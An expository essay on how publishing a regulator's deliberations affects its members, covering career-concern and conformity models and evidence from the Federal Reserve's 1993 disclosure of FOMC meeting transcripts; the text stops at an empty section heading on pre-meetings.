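# Publishing a Regulator's Deliberations and What It Does to the Regulator

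## What a deciding body can publish and why it might change what members say

Central banks, licensing boards and safety regulators usually decide by committee. The members first deliberate, meaning they exchange reasons, and then decide. Most of these bodies announce their decisions, but they differ a great deal in how much of the deliberation they let outsiders see, and how soon.

If the members of a regulator learn that transcripts of all their future meetings will be published with their names, they may behave differently even though the law, the evidence and the membership are unchanged. They may read the files more closely before a meeting. They may also keep doubts to themselves, or settle the matter by telephone the night before. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, had to adjust to news of this kind in 1993. The effect of publication on members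 matters especially for a body that has to hold to one purpose for decades, such as an AI custodian, whose job is to guard against catastrophic harm from AI over a long period.

### Forms of disclosure

Disclosure comes in six common forms, listed here from the least intrusive to the most.

| Form | What outsiders learn | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | The grounds that the body as a whole gives | Who agreed, and which arguments lost |
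| Summary minutes | The main arguments, often without names | Who made each argument, and in what words |
| Named votes | Who voted for and who against | Why they did |
| Written dissents | The losing member's own reasons | How the discussion went |
| Delayed transcripts | Every remark in the meeting, years later | Anything members said elsewhere |
| Live open meetings | Every remark as the speaker makes it | Anything members said elsewhere |

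The order is only rough, because each form can vary in three ways. The first is the publication lag, the time between a meeting and the release of its record. A member may worry less about a transcript due in thirty years than about a named vote due tomorrow. The second is attribution, whether the record names the member who made each statement or cast each vote. The third is the stage of the discussion that the record covers. At FOMC meetings, members first discuss the economic situation, for which they prepare in advance, and then discuss what to do about interest rates, which is more improvised. A rule that opened only the first discussion to the public would reveal mostly prepared speeches.

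Central banks have differed widely in which records of their meetings they publish. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares three of them as of 2014. The Federal Reserve released minutes, and transcripts after five years. The Bank of England released only minutes. The European Central Bank had released neither and was due to release its minutes after thirty years, though its president explained each decision at a press conference. Both European banks have since become more open.

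The forms of publication also reveal different kinds of disagreement. Voiced dissent is disagreement that a member states in discussion, whether or not the member then votes against the decision. Formal dissent is a recorded vote against the decision, with or without published reasons. If a body publishes only votes, outsiders see formal dissent, but they can't see that a member argued hard against a decision before voting with the majority unless someone publishes the discussion.

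### Career concerns and the discipline effect

Economists who study this question start from career concerns, a member's interest in what outsiders will think of his or her competence. Members can care because a reputation for expertise leads to better jobs, or simply out of pride. Hansen and colleagues include the wider central-banking profession, financial markets and politicians among the possible audiences. They argue that when deliberations are published after five years, career concerns are the main way publication could affect what members say, because remarks that old hardly change expectations about future policy.

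Bengt Holmström built the standard model of how such concerns make people work. A manager has some level of ability that nobody knows exactly, herself included. In each period she produces output equal to her ability plus her effort plus random noise. The market sees only the output, and pays her in each period whatever it then expects her to produce. Extra effort today therefore makes her look abler tomorrow. In equilibrium the market anticipates the effort and subtracts it, so she fools nobody. She has to keep it up all the same, because a slack period would look like a lack of talent. She works up to the point where

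g′(a*) = Σ βˢ · h_ε / (h_t + s·h_ε), summed over s = 1, 2, 3, …

Here a* is her effort and g′(a*) is the cost to her of one more unit of it. The index s counts periods into the future, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on pay one period later. h_t is the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the market's belief about her ability at time t, and it grows as her track record lengthens. h_ε is the precision of one period's output as a sign of ability. Holmström's printed version began the sum one period too early. The market pays in advance, so today's effort can only affect later pay, and *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects the error.

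Hansen and colleagues apply this to a committee by treating effort as the time a member spends studying the economy between meetings, and publication as a rise in h_ε, because outsiders who can read what a member said get a clearer view of her work. Members therefore prepare better, which is called the discipline effect.

For example, if β is 1 and publication raises h_ε from 1 to 3, the first term of the sum rises from 0.50 to 0.75 for a newcomer, about whom outsiders know little (h_t = 1), and from 0.10 to 0.25 for a veteran (h_t = 9). Counting only this term, the newcomer has the stronger incentive both before and after publication, and publication raises it by 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the veteran.

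Hansen and colleagues take this to be the general pattern and expect discipline to be strongest early in a career. The formula does not quite guarantee that. In the second term of the sum, the veteran gains slightly more than the newcomer (0.11 against 0.10), because clearer output also means that later evidence soon outweighs whatever a newcomer does today. Over the whole sum, the ranking depends on how far ahead members look. The newcomer gains more when β is 0.5 (0.16 against 0.12), and the veteran gains more when β is 0.9 (0.47 against 0.40). When β is exactly 1, the sum is infinite, so the two cannot be compared. A researcher who looks for career concerns by comparing newcomers with veterans is therefore assuming something about members' patience as well as their reputations.

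In the version above, ability is fixed, so observers eventually become sure of it and the incentive fades. Holmström also let ability drift over time. The incentive then settles at β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ), where μ is the share of weight observers give their existing opinion when they see new output. As long as μ stays below 1, observers never become so sure of a member's ability that the member can stop trying. This version seems to describe a regulator better when its subject keeps changing, because a reputation earned on last decade's problems is weak evidence of how well a member will handle new ones.

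Discipline may not matter much in practice. In *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018), the wish to look expert to fellow members gives a member a stronger incentive to become informed than the wish to look expert to outsiders. If so, members of a closed committee may prepare well anyway, and publication adds less than Holmström's formula suggests. The effort problem is also probably secondary at the FOMC, according to *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), because its members have large professional staffs and know how much their decisions matter. A small agency with few analysts may have more room for improvement.

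### The conformity effect

The same concern for reputation can make members suppress disagreement because outsiders will see it, which is called the conformity effect. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) gives the clearest derivation.

Suppose the two members of a committee have to judge whether a project is good or bad. Each is competent with probability 1/2, and neither knows whether he is. A competent member sees the truth, while an incompetent one does no better than a coin flip. On average, out of sixteen such committees, four have two competent members, eight have one, and four have none. The four fully competent committees always agree, and the other twelve agree half the time by luck. Ten committees therefore agree, and twelve of their twenty members are competent. The other six disagree, and four of their twelve members are competent. An outsider who sees agreement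 should believe that a given member is competent with probability 0.60, compared with 0.33 if the members disagree.

Disagreement hurts the reputations of both members, including the one who was right, because it shows that at least one of them is incompetent and the outsider cannot tell which. So both want to hide it, whichever side won. An earlier version of *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) quotes a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve Board on the practice: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

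Visser and Swank conclude that reputation makes the unconventional decision too attractive even when a committee meets in private, so a closed committee is not a neutral baseline in this model. Suppose that outsiders see only the decision, that a project goes ahead only if both members vote for it, and that it looks like a bad bet without further evidence, which makes adoption the unconventional decision. Adoption then reveals that both members liked the project, while rejection may mean that both disliked it or that they split. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, restate the formulas for this case, which give members a reputation of 0.60 after adoption and about 0.45 after rejection. Members who privately disagree can therefore gain about 0.15 in reputation by adopting a project they ought to reject. If adopting it on mixed evidence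 lowers expected project value by 0.1, they begin to do so once a unit of reputation is worth more to them than about 0.69 of a unit of project value. Outsiders allow for this temptation, which narrows the reputation gap but does not close it.

Publishing the discussion makes disagreement more damaging to members' reputations. In the same example, an outsider who sees the split directly lowers their estimate of each member's competence from 0.60 to 0.33, a loss of 0.27, compared with 0.15 after a bare rejection. Once members start to hide their splits, agreement becomes weaker evidence of competence and the difference shrinks, but members still have a clear incentive to stop disagreeing or to move their disagreements out of the recorded meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, expect them to hold pre-meetings, informal discussions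 in which members settle matters beforehand.

However, members may also conform when they meet in private. Visser and Swank take their main historical illustration from the psychologist Irving Janis, who studied the group that approved the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The CIA officials who had developed the plan described it too favorably, and others who had serious reservations mostly kept quiet. Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, admitted that he held back for fear of seeming presumptuous, as a college professor taking issue with the heads of great institutions. Nobody expected a transcript. Schlesinger was worried about how he would look to the other people in the meeting, and keeping a meeting secret doesn't remove that worry.

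Renes and Visser tested the model in a laboratory and found more support for its predictions about assessors than for those about members. Half the subjects formed two-member committees, and the other half assessed how able those members were. In some treatments, committee members earned more when the assessments were higher. As the model predicts, assessors thought better of committees that adopted the risky project. But committees paid for their reputation adopted it on conflicting evidence no more often than committees with no reputation at stake. Assessors also learned a good deal from members' statements about how confident they were, although in the model such statements are uninformative when members care about looking able. These results lower confidence in the conformity effect but don't rule it out, because real members have careers behind them and years to learn what makes them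 look able.

### Publishing actions and publishing consequences

In Holmström's model, the manager gains nothing by hiding her output, and an earlier result of his implies that more information about an agent never hurts the employer in a standard contract. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed where this stops being true. In his model, information about the results of an expert's action is always useful, but information about the action itself can do harm.

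His example has one expert and two equally likely states of the world, 1 and 0. The expert is equally likely to be good or bad and does not know which. A bad expert's signal is random in both states, while a good expert's signal is always correct in state 1 but random in state 0. Signal 1 therefore reflects better on the expert, who is good with probability 3/5 after receiving it, compared with 1/3 after receiving signal 0.

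Suppose first that outsiders learn only whether the expert's choice was right. The expert then does best by following the signal, and is right 5/8 of the time. If outsiders also see the choice, an expert with signal 0 will want to pretend to have seen 1, because choosing 1 never looks worse and sometimes looks better. Outsiders understand this, so they can no longer learn anything from the choice. At best, the expert is then right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and outsiders know no more about the expert's ability than they did at the start.

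The example depends on the good expert's skill being uneven. If the good expert also recognises state 0 at least three-quarters of the time, the temptation disappears and publishing the choice does no harm. Either case could arise in a regulator. Every safety official has a reason to report a hazard if competent officials differ from incompetent ones mainly in spotting real hazards, but officials have less to gain by pretending if skill shows equally in clearing what is safe.

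In Prat's model, only the risk of a visible failure deters an expert from following the crowd against his own evidence. A body can therefore publish more about its actions when their consequences are easier to observe. Prat infers that outsiders should not learn of a decision before they can see its results, and finds a similar practice in Sweden. That country has the oldest freedom-of-information law, but gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have carried it out. The US Supreme Court made a related point in *US v. Nixon* (1974), writing that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances".

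This argument creates a problem for bodies that guard against rare disasters. If a regulator blocks something dangerous, outsiders may never find out whether it would have caused a disaster. Delaying publication by five or even thirty years does not help if the consequence stays invisible. By Prat's reasoning, publishing individual positions is riskiest for these bodies. But people will also press hardest to see their deliberations, because their results give outsiders the least to judge them by.

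### Members who know how good they are

In Visser and Swank's model the members do not know whether they are competent, and in Prat's the expert does not know either. If they do know, the prediction can reverse. A well-informed member more often has reason to reject the obvious answer, so outsiders come to associate surprising positions with skill. A member who knows that his information is poor can then take a surprising position to look clever. Hansen and colleagues, summarising this literature, say that experts conform when they are unsure of their ability and exaggerate their differences from others when they know it. Publishing deliberations strengthens whichever of these tendencies members already have.

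*Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) analyses how publishing individual votes changes the way committee members vote. When outsiders see only the group's decision, they judge each member by it, and members lean towards whatever the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would. When individual votes are public, this effect disappears and the committee accepts more reforms. However, some of the extra votes for reform come from members who want to stand out, and Levy finds that a secret vote under the right rule may produce better decisions than an open one.

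Whether named votes make a regulator more cautious depends on what counts as a reform under its voting rule. If the rule requires a supermajority to license something hazardous, open voting would make refusals less common than secret voting would. If it requires a supermajority to shut something down, open voting would make shutdowns more common.

### Mission drift and the public record

All these models concern skill, but openness might also help keep an institution to its purpose. Mission drift is an institution's gradual departure from the purpose its founders gave it. It is hard to see from decisions alone, because a regulator's cases differ from year to year. Suppose a licensing body refuses an application in its second year because the applicant has not done a certain safety test, and in its twelfth year approves a similar application without the test. Someone who sees only the decisions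 cannot tell whether the facts changed or the body drifted from its purpose.

Published reasons let outsiders compare a body's reasoning today with its reasoning ten years ago, and both with its mandate. If the early refusal rested on the missing test and the later approval rests on the cost of delay to the industry, outsiders can see the change. Attributing reasons to named members also shows whether new members brought in the new reasoning or old members changed their minds, and a record of the deliberation shows whether anyone mentioned the test. None of this settles whether the change was a mistake, since the body may have learned that the test was useless. But it will have to say so publicly, and critics can respond.

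Members who expect this comparison may also restrain themselves. Iaryczower and colleagues add to the usual list a motive they call mimicking. Members have policy leanings but want outsiders to think them unbiased as well as competent, so they suppress those leanings under publicity. From FOMC records of 1970 to 2008, they estimate that this force generally outweighs the distortions from conformity and its opposite. Mimicking is the closest thing in this literature to a mechanism against drift. On this account, a member who has grown too fond of the industry he regulates would hide it by voting as an impartial member would. The estimate depends heavily on the structure of their model, which includes a type of member who sees the true state of the economy and always votes accordingly. People also have a fairly clear idea of what an unbiased monetary policy recommendation looks like in a boom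 or a recession. In a field where nobody agrees on that, members have nothing definite to mimic.

The effect of publicity also depends on who is watching, because career concerns make members more likely to act as the people whose opinion they value expect. Publicity supports the regulator's mandate if those people care about it, but may speed up drift away from it if they are the member's likely next employers in the regulated industry.

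The conformity effect also applies to the member who could stop the drift from inside. Early on, a member who says that the body is leaving its purpose behind will usually be in a minority, and a public record makes that view harder to voice. Members may then leave it unsaid, or say it only where nobody keeps a record. The move of real deliberation from a recorded setting to an unrecorded one is called displacement, and it would defeat the comparison. Outsiders would be comparing carefully drafted statements of reasons, and could find no change in a body that had changed its mind years before.

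## How Federal Reserve officials argued before and after their transcripts became public

The FOMC is an unusually good test of these predictions because researchers can compare how the same people argued before and after they came to expect outside readers. For years, most members believed that their discussions of interest rates were private. In October 1993 they learned that staff had kept transcripts of nearly everything said at their meetings, and they soon had to assume that outsiders would eventually read what they said from then on.

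Nineteen people take part in these meetings. Seven are governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, whom the US president nominates. The other twelve are presidents of regional Reserve Banks, whom local boards of directors appoint. All nineteen speak, but only twelve vote at a time: the governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other presidents in rotation. Alan Greenspan chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006.

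### The record that ended in 1976

The committee's staff had written detailed minutes since the 1930s that attributed views to members by name, but for decades the Fed published only a thin annual summary. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd 2016), a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, describes how this changed. In 1964 Representative Wright Patman, a persistent critic of the Fed, asked for the minutes of recent meetings. Chairman William McChesney Martin refused, but he persuaded the committee to release the minutes of all meetings before 1961. Many members had been reluctant because they doubted the documents would teach the public much and feared that publication would inhibit discussion.

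When the Freedom of Information Act took effect in 1967, Fed officials worried that it would force them to release the detailed minutes too soon, so they split the minutes into two documents. One gave the attendance and a few paragraphs on the decision, and the Fed released it after about 90 days. The other, the Memorandum of Discussion, was a narrative of the meeting that might run to 100 pages, and the Fed released it after five years.

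In 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, sued for the records of two recent meetings. A district court ruled against the Fed early in 1976, and the committee appointed a subcommittee to work out a response, according to a Federal Reserve memo of October 1992. Later that year, the demand for faster disclosure led the committee to stop producing the Memorandum, which the public had been able to read after five years.

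Staff kept taping the meetings. Todd, drawing on a history of the committee's communication by David Lindsey, dates the taping to about 1973 or 1974. Staff typed up each tape to help them write the short minutes and later recorded over it. Most members did not know that staff also filed a copy of the typed text. Notes on the Crises (2026), a blog, suggests they kept the copies in case a lawsuit or a new policy obliged the Fed to reconstruct the missing Memoranda. Stephen Axilrod, the staff director, tried to get permission to destroy the transcripts, but nobody would agree, so he kept putting them in a drawer.

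### The disclosure of October 1993

Henry Gonzalez, a Texas congressman who had attacked the Fed throughout his career, became chairman of the House Banking Committee in 1989. He wanted the Fed to videotape its meetings and release the tapes in as little as 60 days. Apparent leaks strengthened his case. The Fed kept each decision secret for about six weeks, but *The Wall Street Journal* regularly printed accurate accounts within days.

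At the end of 1992 Gonzalez wrote to ask the members whether they knew of anyone taping and transcribing their meetings for a permanent record. *Look Who's Talking Too*, a magazine article on the affair, quotes the reply of Thomas Melzer, president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, as typical: "I would be strongly opposed to any literal record of FOMC deliberations."

Members held conference calls on 5 and 15 October 1993 to coordinate their testimony to Gonzalez's committee, as American Banker reported in *Gonzalez says he has notes on FOMC discussions*. Most of them first heard of the transcripts around the second call. On 19 October, sixteen Fed officials testified in person and two more in writing. The committee had asked them about records of the meetings, but none of them disclosed the transcripts, according to The Texas Observer (1994). Greenspan acknowledged that staff taped the meetings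 to help with the minutes, and said they then recorded over the tapes. This was accurate but left out the typed copies. Gonzalez later announced that he had detailed notes of the 15 October call, and the Fed had to decide what to do with seventeen years of transcripts.

By November the Federal Reserve had received six Freedom of Information Act requests for the transcripts, according to a Fed memo from that month. The committee quickly agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. It made no immediate promise about future meetings, but by July 1994 a subcommittee had recommended the same five-year delay for their transcripts, and the policy became formal on 2 February 1995. Several members would have accepted a three-year delay. Todd reports that Greenspan and others preferred five years mainly because they thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend. In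 practice some transcripts take six years to appear, because the Fed releases a full calendar year at a time.

The new policy restored the publication lag of the old Memorandum of Discussion, this time with members' own words instead of a summary.

### Greenspan's warning and the natural experiment

Greenspan told the House Banking Committee in 1993 that members often tested new ideas in discussion and rejected many of them. He feared that if they had to worry about half-formed thoughts soon becoming public, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". This is a practitioner's description of the conformity effect. He also worried that markets would react to members' remarks about possible future moves and leave the committee less free to act. A five-year lag removes most of the worry about markets, but not the first one.

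Economists call the episode a natural experiment because an event outside the researchers' control suddenly changed one condition, for reasons unrelated to what they want to measure. The Fed opened its transcripts because Gonzalez pressed it and the archive came to light, not because its discussions had become dull or quarrelsome. Staff had secretly kept the transcripts, so researchers have a nearly verbatim record of what members said when they thought there would be none.

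Some members already knew of the archive before its existence became public. Hansen and colleagues, relying on Lindsey, name four who learned of it earlier in 1993: Melzer, president Edward Boehne, and governors David Mullins and Wayne Angell. Iaryczower and colleagues report that Melzer later testified that he had known since 1989. Todd thinks some governors had probably known for years. One participant recalled in Forbes that he had taken the small microphones in the committee's table for amplifiers. He also said that the Reserve Bank presidents "certainly" did not know, but that cannot be true of all of them. Members who knew, or who saw Gonzalez's campaign coming, may already have been guarding their words. The "before" period would then be less private than researchers assume, and researchers would tend to underestimate the effect of publication.

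Another change at the Fed could bias the estimates in either direction. In 1994 the Fed also began to announce its decisions promptly after each meeting instead of weeks later, and it formalised this practice in 1995 together with the transcript policy. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 therefore measures the combined effect of publishing transcripts and announcing decisions promptly.

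### Whether members disagreed less

Votes understate disagreement at the FOMC. Iaryczower and colleagues calculate that, between 1970 and 2008, members disagreed with the final decision in 22% of the recommendations they voiced but formally dissented in only 7% of votes. Studying the rest of the disagreement requires reading the transcripts.

Meade (2005) measured how often Federal Reserve officials disagreed with Greenspan in the policy discussions of 1989 to 1997. Greenspan usually opened the discussion by proposing an interest rate, and Meade recorded whether each speaker agreed, wanted a lower rate or wanted a higher one. Across 1,205 such statements, members with a vote disagreed with the proposed rate 11.8% of the time, and members without one 19.3%. This may be partly because governors, who always vote, disagree less than Reserve Bank presidents do. Voters and non-voters disagreed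 almost equally often about the "bias", the committee's official leaning about its next move (19.1% and 20.3% of the time).

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these data to test the conformity effect. The 72 meetings they studied took place before and after the 1993 disclosure. They found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew the transcripts would become public. In the earlier version of the paper (Meade and Stasavage 2004), they reported this effect for both interest rates and the bias.

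Iaryczower and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much longer record of 347 meetings and 5,570 recommendations. They counted a member as disagreeing if the member's preferred interest rate differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the disclosure. Their rate of disagreement then fell by 9.6 percentage points, or about a third, allowing for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds. The presidents' rate changed less, by two to four points depending on the specification. The estimate for governors is only about twice its standard error, so the true fall could be much smaller or much larger.

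Their longer record also creates a problem, because they treat all meetings before November 1993 as private. Until 1976, staff still wrote the Memorandum of Discussion, and members knew that the public would read it after five years, so about a quarter of the supposedly private period was not private. If publication discourages disagreement, including these years should make the estimated fall in disagreement too small. But the 1970s differed from the 1990s in many other ways, including much higher inflation, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

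They also found that publication changed what presidents disagreed about. Before 1993, unemployment in a president's own district had no clear effect on how often he or she disagreed with the chairman, but afterwards it did. When unemployment in the district was three points below the national rate, the typical president disagreed 29% of the time and wanted interest rates 0.14 points higher than the committee chose. When it was a little more than three points above the national rate, predicted disagreement fell to zero and the preferred rate was 0.14 points lower than the committee's. Wanting to look like good national economists should not, by itself, have made members more sensitive to local conditions. Presidents answer to local directors, and they may have started speaking with those directors in mind.

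### How the meetings changed

Hansen and colleagues analysed the full text of the discussions, because counting disagreements doesn't show how members argued. They built their measures from the transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan, then focused on the four years on either side of the disclosure. Their main analysis follows only the nineteen members who were serving when the news broke, so that new appointments don't distort the results. These members made about three-quarters of the contributions in the period.

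"Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC" analyses the two main parts of each meeting separately. The discipline effect should be clearest in the economic discussion, which members prepare for, and the conformity effect in the policy discussion, where they have to react to Greenspan's proposal.

Some of the measures are simple counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. The percentages below show how the average member's contribution to a meeting changed after the disclosure, allowing for recessions, economic uncertainty, the length of the meeting and the number of members with doctorates.

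| Contribution per member | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% |
| Statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

The policy discussion changed the most. Members spoke about six times each before the disclosure and about five times afterwards, but they said more in total, so the average statement grew about 50% longer. Fewer questions and longer statements suggest that members were reading out positions more often and answering each other less. This resembles what Greenspan had predicted, though "bland" may be unfair, since members also cited many more numbers. Todd, who simply read the transcripts, also noticed that many members took a more formal tone.

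Hansen and colleagues also used topic modelling to find out what members talked about. The program takes a large number of unlabelled statements, finds words that tend to occur together, and produces a set of topics, each of which is a list of words with weights. One topic might give high weights to words about inflation and another to words about trade. Every statement is a mixture of topics, so a member's remarks might be 30% about inflation and 10% about trade. The researchers set the number of topics at forty. They named some of them for convenience, but the names don't affect the calculations.

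They then combined the topics with Meade's hand-coded data to see which topics members raised when they disagreed with Greenspan. They used this to estimate, from the topics a member raised, how likely that member was to be agreeing with him. Averaged over all members, this predicted agreement fell by 1.3% after 1993, a change that could easily be due to chance. Meade and Stasavage had found less disagreement in the same years, so whether the evidence shows that members as a whole disagreed less depends on how one measures disagreement. There is stronger evidence that they made fewer, longer statements.

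Other studies of the transcripts reached similar conclusions about the form of the meetings. Hansen and colleagues report that Woolley and Gardner (2017) found fewer speakers per hundred words of transcript over this period. That is what one would expect if speeches had replaced exchanges. Acosta (2015) and Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg (2015) also analysed the text by computer. However, Hansen and colleagues point out that these studies look for conformity rather than discipline, and that they compare average behaviour before and after 1993. If something else changed at the same time, it would tend to affect all their results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

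Several other things changed around the same time, including the transcripts themselves. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page, staff lightly edited speakers' words from the 1994 meetings on to make them easier to follow. Cutting brief interjections such as "yes" or "could you repeat that?" would reduce the number of statements and questions even if the meetings had not changed. Because the editing began at nearly the same time as publication, the simple comparison cannot separate their effects on those two counts. Editing seems unlikely to explain the extra words and numbers, since editors usually shorten text.

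The earlier period also included the recession of 1990–91, while the later one was a steady expansion, and the topics members discussed varied with the business cycle. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, who may have encouraged technical talk even among members already serving. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published an influential paper that may have made discussions of monetary policy more technical at every central bank.

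### Newer members compared with longer-serving ones

To deal with these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared members with each other. A recession or a new editing policy affects everyone at a meeting. Career concerns should affect newcomers most, so the researchers asked whether newer members changed more than their longer-serving colleagues did. They estimated

y = αᵢ + δₜ + η·E + φ·(T × E) + ε

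y measures what member i did at meeting t, such as the number of questions asked. αᵢ stands for the member's usual habits, and δₜ for anything that affected all members at that meeting. E is the number of years the member has worked in the Federal Reserve system, including years before joining the committee. T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterwards, and ε is noise. The important quantity is φ, which measures how much the effect of an extra year's experience changed after the disclosure.

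For questions in the policy discussion, φ is 0.026 per year of experience, or 0.52 over twenty years. Relative to a colleague with twenty more years in the system, a newer member therefore asked about half a question less per meeting after the disclosure than the earlier pattern would suggest. Hansen and colleagues express such differences as a percentage of the average before the disclosure.

They also ran a placebo test to check whether newer members had already been drifting apart from their colleagues before the disclosure. They pretended that the disclosure had happened in October 1990 and looked for the same effects in the meetings before the real one. In the table, every figure for the real disclosure (first column) is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but no figure for the placebo test (second column) is.

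| Change in newer members relative to colleagues with twenty more years | After the real disclosure | After the placebo date |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +48.1% | +47.5% |
| Time spent on data, economic discussion | +24.3% | −17.5% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −33.7% | −18.7% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −52.1% | −24.3% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +77.8% | −27.4% |
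| Predicted agreement with Greenspan, policy discussion | +3.5% | −0.1% |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that publishing the transcripts led to both more preparation and more conformity. In the economic discussion, newer members cited more data and covered subjects that their colleagues did not, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and sounded more in agreement with the chairman.

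The evidence for discipline is weaker than the first column suggests. The placebo estimate for numbers in the economic discussion, 47.5%, is almost as large as the real one. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to noise, and they may be right, because the placebo estimate comes from fewer meetings and is very imprecise. But an estimate this imprecise can't rule out an earlier trend. The result for time spent on data doesn't have this problem, but it shrank from 24.3% to 0.2% when they re-estimated the same forty-topic model and kept a different run of the algorithm. The rise in numbers cited in the policy discussion holds up better in the placebo test, but its size is uncertain. The increase of about 1.6 numbers per meeting is 78% of the average implied by this analysis but only 39% of the average implied by the before-and-after comparison.

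Citing numbers is also an imperfect sign of preparation. A member who has studied the economy closely will probably cite more figures, but so will one who has an assistant add them to a speech, which is easy on a committee with large research staffs.

The conformity results are mixed too. Predicted agreement rises by 3.5%, or three percentage points on a base of about 86%, which would remove roughly a fifth of the predicted disagreement. The rise is no longer significant when the researchers use seventy topics instead of forty. When they replace the prediction with Meade and Stasavage's record of who actually disagreed, they again find no significant difference between newer and longer-serving members, although the estimate is in the expected direction. The fall in statements and questions is more robust. It remains when they drop the four members who knew about the archive early, and when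 they leave out the year of uncertainty from July 1993 to July 1994. The placebo estimates are about half as large, so part of the fall may have begun earlier.

The clearest finding is that newer members took less part in the discussion after the transcripts became public. This matters even if they disagreed as often as before. Members can expose a weak argument by asking a question, without committing themselves to the other side, and newcomers may be more likely than longer-serving members to question assumptions their colleagues no longer notice. A regulator that loses those questions loses one of its checks on mission drift, and a count of dissents would not show that loss.

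The results were stronger among the Reserve Bank presidents alone, with a relative fall of 80.9% in questions and 59.5% in statements. Hansen and colleagues suggest that presidents worry more about outside opinion because they answer to their own boards and also face scrutiny from Congress. This seems to conflict with Iaryczower and colleagues, who found that governors reduced their disagreement more than presidents did. But Hansen and colleagues compare presidents with each other, while Iaryczower and colleagues compare them with governors, so both could be right if newer presidents became quieter while longer-serving ones kept disagreeing.

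Experience is also only a rough measure of career concerns. Alan Blinder joined the Board in 1994 with no years in the Federal Reserve system, but he was already a well-known monetary economist. He is not among the nineteen members in the main analysis. If he were, αᵢ would absorb his usual way of speaking, but not a difference in how strongly he reacted to publication. Holmström's model also does not guarantee that newcomers react more strongly. A simpler explanation is that newer members may have adapted faster to the new style of meeting because they had fewer habits to break, whatever they thought about their reputations.

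Newcomers also had reasons to be careful before 1993. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, said in a 1987 book that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors." Nobody expected transcripts then, so publication may have added to a caution that already came from inside the Fed.

### Whether newer members gained influence

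If newer members prepared more but spoke less freely, the committee could have gained or lost information overall. Hansen and colleagues tried to settle which by measuring members' influence. They reasoned that other members will take up a member's subjects more often if that member's remarks are more informative.

Their score works like PageRank, the method for ranking web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages. A member scores well if others later talk about the same topics, and especially if those others score well themselves. For each pair of members, the researchers measured how closely the topics that one raised in the economic discussion matched the topics that the other raised later in the policy discussion. They put these figures into a table, W, and scaled it so that every listener has the same total amount of attention to share out. The scores, w, are the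 solution to

Ww = w

Each member's score is therefore the sum of the shares of attention he or she receives from everyone, with each share weighted by the score of the person giving it. A second version of the score compares the policy discussion at one meeting with that at the next. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, thought that influence often worked this way, with arguments made at one meeting having their effect at a later one.

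After the disclosure, newer members gained influence relative to colleagues with twenty more years of experience. Within a meeting, the gain was between 1.8% and 6.7%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. From one meeting to the next, it was between 0.8% and 5.5% for influence on the committee as a whole, and between 1.6% and 12.4% for influence on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues give the last result special weight because the committee rarely, if ever, adopted a policy Greenspan opposed. They infer that newer members' remarks had become more informative on balance, and therefore that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

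That inference is open to doubt because the score measures similarity, not persuasion. A new member who works out what Greenspan is likely to talk about at the next meeting and raises it first will look influential even if Greenspan never listened. Conformity could also raise the score, because a member who keeps to the subjects everyone else is discussing will resemble the committee at the next meeting if those subjects carry over. On one of the three measures of similarity, newer members did become significantly more like their colleagues in the policy discussion, and that same measure showed the largest gains in influence from one meeting to the next.

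The scores within a meeting are less open to this objection, because they start from the economic discussion, where newer members became less like their colleagues. But in a placebo test using the false date of October 1990, newer members' influence within meetings rose by between 2.4% and 7.8%, slightly more than after the real disclosure. These placebo estimates are not statistically significant, but they make it hard to attribute the later rise to publication. The placebo estimates for influence between meetings are mostly close to zero, so that measure passes the test, but conformity could explain its result.

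Hansen and colleagues say their findings do not show that monetary policy improved. A committee can take up a subject that a newcomer raised and still draw the wrong conclusion about it. Showing that discipline outweighed conformity would require evidence that members' recommendations became more accurate, or that Greenspan changed his mind because of something a newer member had said.

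## Whether the Federal Reserve's real debate moved elsewhere and whether decisions got worse

Members who disagree less in a recorded meeting may have stopped disagreeing, or they may have argued beforehand. When Greenspan resisted Congress's demands for openness, he predicted that a "tendency would arise for one-on-one pre-meeting discussions" and that the public meeting would merely announce what members had already agreed. If he was right, the committee may have lost less debate than the quieter transcripts suggest, and outsiders may have learned less from reading them.

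### The pre-meeting model

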